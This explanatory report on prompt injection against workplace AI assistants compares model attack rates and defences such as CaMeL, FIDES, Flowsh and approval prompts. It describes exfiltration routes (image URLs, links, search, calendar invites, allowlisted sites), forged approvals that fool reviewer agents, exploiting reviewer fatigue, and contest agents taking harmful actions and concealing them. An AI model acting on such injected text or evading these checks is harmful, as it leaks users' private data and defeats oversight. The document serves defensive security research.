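Attackers can also practise, since anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and test wording on it without the intended victim seeing. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15–50% of successful attacks also work on other models, based on an earlier Gray Swan contest in which attackers broke all the agents tested. Practising on the victim's own assistant is riskier because failed attempts leave traces, which is why David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

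### Scores for current models

In Anthropic's published results, the success rate of prompt injection varies greatly with what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. They helped much more in a later test of Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, where they cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

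Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the current Fable 5.2, did better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. That is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If it is the rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best score on a Gray Swan injection benchmark as of June 2026.

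Failure rates vary widely between OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, nearly 14 times Astra's.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
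| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan contest attacks | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan contest attacks | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 2.87% | Cross |

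The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tests used different attacks and tasks. None of the tests measured Copilot or another complete workplace assistant.

A new model may also be less resistant than the last. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol acknowledges regressions in resistance to jailbreaks (summarised in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

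Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat's comparison, made before Gemini 4, found that Google claimed increased resistance but published no injection rate. PromptArmor, which has an interest in advertising a strong test, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the other known benchmarks but is not immune.

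In a three-week Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to make 13 models from different developers act against their users. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, not counting the contestants' time.

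A larger contest ended on 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect both jailbreaks and injections, so these rates don't measure injection alone.

### How much protection is enough

People keep using email filters even though they miss some spam and fraud, and the same reasoning applies to injection classifiers. Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tested but still call them useful against unsophisticated attackers. In the November contest, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants managed at least one break. A defence that stops the other three-quarters is worth having, especially if it costs little and rarely blocks genuine mail.

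The comparison has limits. A spam message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of Dana's time, whereas one successful injection could reveal the target price for a whole contract. Suppose her assistant reads 200 malicious emails a year and follows 0.21% of them. The expected number of successes is

200 × 0.0021 = 0.42 a year,

or about one every two and a half years. If the assistant can only suggest meeting times, Dana can live with that. Lee probably can't accept the same rate for an assistant that can open the restructuring file and send email. David C's advice is that a language model may be the wrong tool when a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

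A more fundamental objection is that security does not require attacks to be impossible. Someone could guess an encryption key on the first try, but the odds are too small to worry about. If models kept improving at the rate OpenAI reports between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, prompt injection might eventually become as impractical as guessing a key.

Good encryption holds up when an attacker works harder, because known methods of attack would need more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that are about that hard to break, but not ones that fail after a day of work on ordinary hardware. No one has shown that fooling a language model is comparably hard. A 0.21% attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and a better attack could raise it quickly. How easily an attacker can adapt therefore matters more than whether the rate on today's tests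 is zero.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some researchers want to change how the model receives text. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate marked sections and trains the model to follow only the request. The separation depends on that training, and Nasr and colleagues found wording for which it failed. Their adaptive attack defeated StruQ in every case they tested, often with text that imitated instructions from the system.

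*ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) goes further by changing the list of numbers that represents each token, depending on whether the token arrived as an instruction or as data. The word "send" in Dana's request is then represented differently from "send" in the supplier's email, starting from the first step of the model's calculation. *ASIDE* reports clearer separation between instructions and data and better resistance to injection, even without special safety training.

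This work seriously challenges the premise that everything reaches the model as one undifferentiated stream. It does not yet overturn the conclusion, which depends more on the fact that some attacks still succeed and attackers can retry. A model that can distinguish the supplier's words from Dana's still has to learn how to treat each, and only tests can show how well it has learned. A parameterised query needs no such tests, because the database's rules prevent the name from becoming a command. To provide similar assurance for a model, researchers would have to show that it can use data to answer without the data redirecting its actions, even when an attacker chooses that data.

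### What the vendors expect

The companies that build these systems do not promise to eliminate prompt injection through training or detection. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Anthropic wrote a month earlier that no browser agent was immune and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that its training had not made any model completely immune, and that the company aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. Microsoft backs up its probabilistic text marking with fixed restrictions that do not depend on the model.

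These statements predate the latest models and might be more optimistic if made today. But OpenAI still compared injection to scams in March 2026. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company treats injection less as an input-filtering problem than as social engineering, the kind of deception fraudsters use on employees. Companies train staff to recognise such fraud, but they also require a second signature on large payments because some employees will be fooled anyway.

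## Designs that hold when the model is misled

Suppose that once the model has read the supplier's email, it writes whatever the supplier wants. The Q1 plan is then safe only if other software, which the email cannot influence, keeps the plan away from the model or keeps the model's output away from the supplier.

### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against building a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. An attacker can use this "lethal trifecta" to make an assistant fetch private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

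Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state, such as a stored record, or communicate externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient, so the rule also covers harm that doesn't involve a leak, such as the payment to account 999. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision.

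Dana's assistant has all three, because it reads the supplier's email, reads the Q1 plan and sends her replies. If the company blocks text from outsiders, the assistant can still answer questions about the plan and send email, but it can't tell her that the supplier has moved a delivery. Keeping that text out is also hard, because a colleague may have pasted part of the supplier's message into the plan.

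If the company removes access to private data instead, the assistant can answer the supplier but can't open the plan, Dana's calendar or the rest of her mailbox. It could acknowledge a new delivery date but couldn't check whether the date suits the company.

If the assistant has no way to send data out, it can still read everything and show Dana a plain-text summary. She has to send any reply herself, and she loses images, links written by the model and live web searches. These limits barely affect her if she only wants to know what is new on the Q1 plan.

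An agent can also switch between these arrangements. In Meta's example, it starts by using the internet without private data, then gains access to internal systems after software has permanently disabled communication. Dana's assistant could exchange emails with the supplier, then lose the ability to send them as soon as she asked about the plan. To send again, she would start a new session with an empty context.

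### Closing the outbound channels

Willison thinks an assistant's ability to send data out is the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. His collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. The mode became available to personal and self-service business accounts in June 2026. OpenAI says that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers when the mode is on. Its security chief recommends the mode for people at elevated risk, since it makes the product less useful.

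For Dana's assistant, the application could refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote. It could also remove the model's links and let the search software add links to the documents it found. The supplier could still influence the words on her screen, but displaying them would not send a request to any outside server.

Many products allow requests only to a list of approved destinations. Such lists failed when Teams and Bing passed data on to attackers, and they can also fail when attackers can collect data at an approved site itself. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, could contact Anthropic's own service, and PromptArmor showed that injected instructions could upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. The default list for Antigravity, Google's programming tool, included a public website where anyone can set up a page and see the requests sent to it.

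Restricting which addresses an assistant can open can fail as well. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site whose links stood for letters, and Claude revealed a user's name, city and employer by following links to spell them out. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

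Code that an assistant runs needs a sandbox without network access, and ReLeak showed that a vendor's claim to provide one may be wrong. A company can test the claim by running code that tries to contact a server the company controls. It also has to check what happens to files the code saves, because other software may open them outside the sandbox.

Suppose that in March, Dana's company stops its assistant from sending data out through images, links and email. In April the assistant becomes able to create calendar events, and an invitation to an outsider delivers whatever text is in the description. In May it gains web search, which sends each query outside the company. A researcher leaked data through the search tool of the office software Notion in 2025 by giving the tool a web address. The March rules still work, but they now cover only three of the five routes by which data can leave.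 Someone therefore has to review the list of routes before each new feature goes live, including features that developers don't think of as communication.

### Choosing the actions before reading the email

Dana sometimes does want her assistant to write to the supplier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents for limited tasks. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

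| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious email can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing to the model, but the model cannot summarise email either |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any email | Change the contents of those calls, such as the text of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a yes, a no or a number | Falsify the result for that email |
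| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the email, and another reads it but has no tools | Distort the text that the reading model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Distort the text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, since the pattern covers only text in the request |

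Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an email assistant and argue that fixing its actions in advance would make it only a little less useful for most requests, because outsiders' text should rarely determine which actions it takes. Dana's request to answer the supplier's question about deliveries needs four steps: read the email, read the plan, write a reply and send it. If those steps are fixed in advance, no text in the email can add another.

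But it doesn't need to, because the model that writes the reply has both texts. A hidden instruction can make the model include the target price, perhaps in characters that don't appear on the screen. The price then goes out in a message that Dana requested, so the software also has to check what data the message contains.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and blocks its movement to places its source does not allow. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, each item's label has two parts. One part records whether the item is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from two items is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both may read the result. For readers R₁ and R₂, that means

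R₁ ∩ R₂,

the same intersection that Bhatt and colleagues use for participants.

Suppose Lee asks for a summary of the week's news, and the search returns the supplier's email and the restructuring file. The email contains an instruction for the model to put the most sensitive fact it can find into an image URL.

| Step | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's request | Yes | Anyone |
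| The supplier's email | No | Lee, supplier |
| The restructuring file | Yes | Human resources staff (including Lee), directors |
| The summary made from them | No | Lee |
| Request to the supplier's image server | No | Supplier is not on the list, so software blocks it |

The check compares labels rather than wording, so it also blocks a fact that has been encoded or translated. It has to cover everything that can send data. By default, Costa and colleagues check only tool calls and treat an answer to the user as harmless. An application that loads images in its answers would also have to check the answers.

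They describe two basic policies. The first lets an agent take a consequential action only if the action resulted from trusted data alone. The second lets an agent send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A developer can require both, or allow an outgoing message that meets either one. The looser rule would let Dana send the supplier a page of the plan when no outsider's text is in the context, because the software can assume she meant to. Once the supplier's email is in the context, the message meets neither policy.

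Labels can also block harmless work. If Lee wants to send the summary to the directors, the software blocks it because the supplier's email wasn't addressed to them. Each new item in a session can only shorten the list of permitted readers, and one outside email makes everything after it untrusted. The company could label suppliers' emails as readable by all staff, but someone has to decide whether that is right for an email about a pay dispute. Another remedy is to keep restricted or untrusted text out of the planning model's context until a task requires it.

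### CaMeL and FIDES

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. If Dana asks for the supplier's delivery dates to go to finance, the program might be:

```
email = find_email(sender="supplier")
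dates = reader("List the delivery dates", email)
send_email(to="finance", body=dates)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. `reader` is a second model without tools. If the email misleads `reader`, the attacker can change the value of `dates` but can't add a line to the program that opens the Q1 plan. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may see it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". One policy could allow suppliers' dates to go to colleagues but block any message to a supplier that contains something drawn from the plan.

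*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, so each request costs more.

In FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, the planning model chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. It sees the result of each action unless that result would make its context less trusted. Software stores those results in variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents. When the planner needs a fact from a variable, it can query an isolated model for an answer in a fixed form. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar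 event, it needs only a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. A single yes or no can't contain an injected instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o. Hiding text in variables without enforcing policies reduced this to 21, and enforcing the policies reduced it to none. The basic agent also had no successful attacks once it had policies, so hiding text mainly helped by preserving usefulness. This table gives the share of tasks completed without any attack:

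| Environment | Basic agent | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

These losses are large, but they were measured with an old model. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models won't eliminate the losses entirely, because some tasks conflict with the policy. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

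The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and no company can do that for attacks it hasn't seen. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, and that a user may paste an attacker's text into a request that the software trusts. The software should instead treat an unlabelled document as untrusted and private, even though this blocks more work at first.

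What FIDES guarantees is called explicit secrecy. It prevents the software from copying restricted data into a message that outsiders can read, but it doesn't cover what they can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose Dana tells her assistant to accept any quote below the target price and ignore the rest. An acceptance contains nothing from the plan, yet it tells the supplier that the target is higher than the quote. If each quote halves the remaining range, ten are enough to find one price among

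2^10 = 1,024.

A human buyer following the same instruction would reveal just as much. Blocking every such inference would stop the assistant from sending almost anything after it had read private data, which Costa and colleagues reject as too restrictive. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated such indirect leaks in their own system.

Neither design guarantees that the assistant's answers are true, and Meta says the same of the Rule of Two. An email could still make the reading model produce an empty summary or a false delivery date, and Dana might plan around it. Labels can at least let the application warn her that a statement came from outside the company.

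The enforcing software can also have faults. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where a program's data can go, and suggests a stricter language. A fault in an interpreter is still easier to deal with than a misled model, because programmers can find and repair the faulty code.

### Newer systems and harder tests

Narisetty and colleagues argue that systems of this kind have mostly been tested against fixed attacks. Many filters looked strong in such tests before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies rules to each tool call, with a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they tried only one such attack, written by hand, on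 one model.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write instructions for screens it hasn't seen, so its programs grew to an average of 213 lines in the most careful version. An attacker can also change what appears on a screen to make the program take a different branch, which the paper calls branch steering. The program still runs only steps that the planner wrote, but the attacker chooses which ones.

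*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the planner the policies in advance, so it can look for a way to finish the task without breaking them. Its system, Prudentia, completed more tasks and needed less human help than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without informing the planner.

The most informative recent test is *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of FIDES's developers. Flowsh applies labels to a shell, the program through which an agent runs commands on a computer. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and sends all network traffic through one checkpoint, so a new program can't send data out by another route. Flowsh treats even a request that only reads a web page as outgoing, because the address can contain data.

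Kim and colleagues gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the injected text had reached it, much as Alhindi did with a script. They used GPT-6.2 Sol for 17 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings from email. When nobody was available to approve anything, the results were:

| Protection | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
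| Typical sandbox with approved destinations | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |

Flowsh failed mostly on tasks that mix untrusted and confidential data, which is the kind of work Dana wants done. It completed 6 of 27 runs (22%) on these tasks, and every task that used only trusted data or only public data. When a person could approve blocked actions, it completed 21 of the 27 mixed-data runs (78%), with about two and a half approvals per completed task.

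Some of the blocked actions were harmless. Flowsh gives each command one label based on everything the command opens, so a file can be labeled confidential because the same command later reads something confidential. More precise tracking would need separate analysis for each programming language.

### What Dana can judge from an approval request

Kim and colleagues' test used a perfect approver, who refused every action the attack had influenced and allowed the rest. Real users are much less reliable. Willison reports that Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous request each among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% of them refused it. People might take more care with their own files, but if Dana did no better than the testers, she would approve about 86 of every 100 dangerous requests. Anthropic says its automatic check would have blocked 89% of these actions, although Rehberger's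 attack has since beaten that check.

The number of requests also matters. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and argues that a safeguard that requires five decisions a day can protect better than one that requires five hundred. An attacker could exploit this limit by triggering many harmless requests before the dangerous one. The paper models reviewer fatigue mathematically and does not test it on people.

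Even when she is alert, Dana can judge only what the request shows her. If the assistant asks whether to send a reply, she can check the recipient and the visible words, but she can't see hidden characters or recognise that a meeting date encodes a revenue figure. With labels, the request could show that the reply contains data from the Q1 plan, that the supplier may not read the plan, and that the supplier's email influenced the text. That would give her a question she can answer, though Kim and colleagues have not tested whether such details improve people's decisions.

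An accurate approval request can also leave out what the action will trigger. Suppose Dana approves saving a summary in a project folder, unaware that a colleague has set up a rule that emails every new file in the folder to the supplier. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programming agents, where one approved command often starts others. In one case, the approved command installed software, and the installation ran a script that changed files. The record named the command correctly but didn't mention the change.

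Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the commands then did. Judged by their stated fields alone, 40 records omitted at least one type of effect. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and adding the project's own settings, which the software could have read in advance, reduced it to 13. They also prove that no rule can reliably allow a safe command and refuse an unsafe one if the two look identical to the approver.

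Predicting a command's effects before asking for approval reduces omissions but can lead to unnecessary requests. In 17 further cases, adding predictions to the records reduced the number of omitted effects from ten to three. But the policy that used these predictions required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which the command did nothing beyond what the original record implied. A rule that required another approval only when the prediction added a new effect led to seven extra approvals, but missed two of the seven cases that needed one.

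### When one agent reviews another

A company might replace the tired person with a second agent that reviews the first one's work. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement with four agents. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, then a reviewer, and finally an executor that could change a database of emails. In one attack, a program that forged approvals replaced the reviewer, and without further protection every unsafe action went ahead.

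They then made the executor check each action against a separate policy and require a signed token valid for one task. No unsafe action went ahead, even though the reviewer still approved all of them. When the attacker had the signing key, the policy check alone still blocked every unsafe action. The token alone blocked none, because the signature showed only that someone with the key had approved the action, not that the company's rules allowed it.

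The perfect score is somewhat less convincing because the first policy came from the same answers the researchers used to mark the test. A separately written policy gave the same result, but the same team wrote it for the same 60 tasks.

In another attack, a document that the researcher agent retrieved contained a forged approval. In response, the reviewer approved no unsafe tasks but rejected 49% of legitimate ones. Adding a model that removed such claims before the review lowered this to 7%. The reviewer then approved an unsafe task in 4.2% of cases, up from none, but the separate policy blocked those actions.
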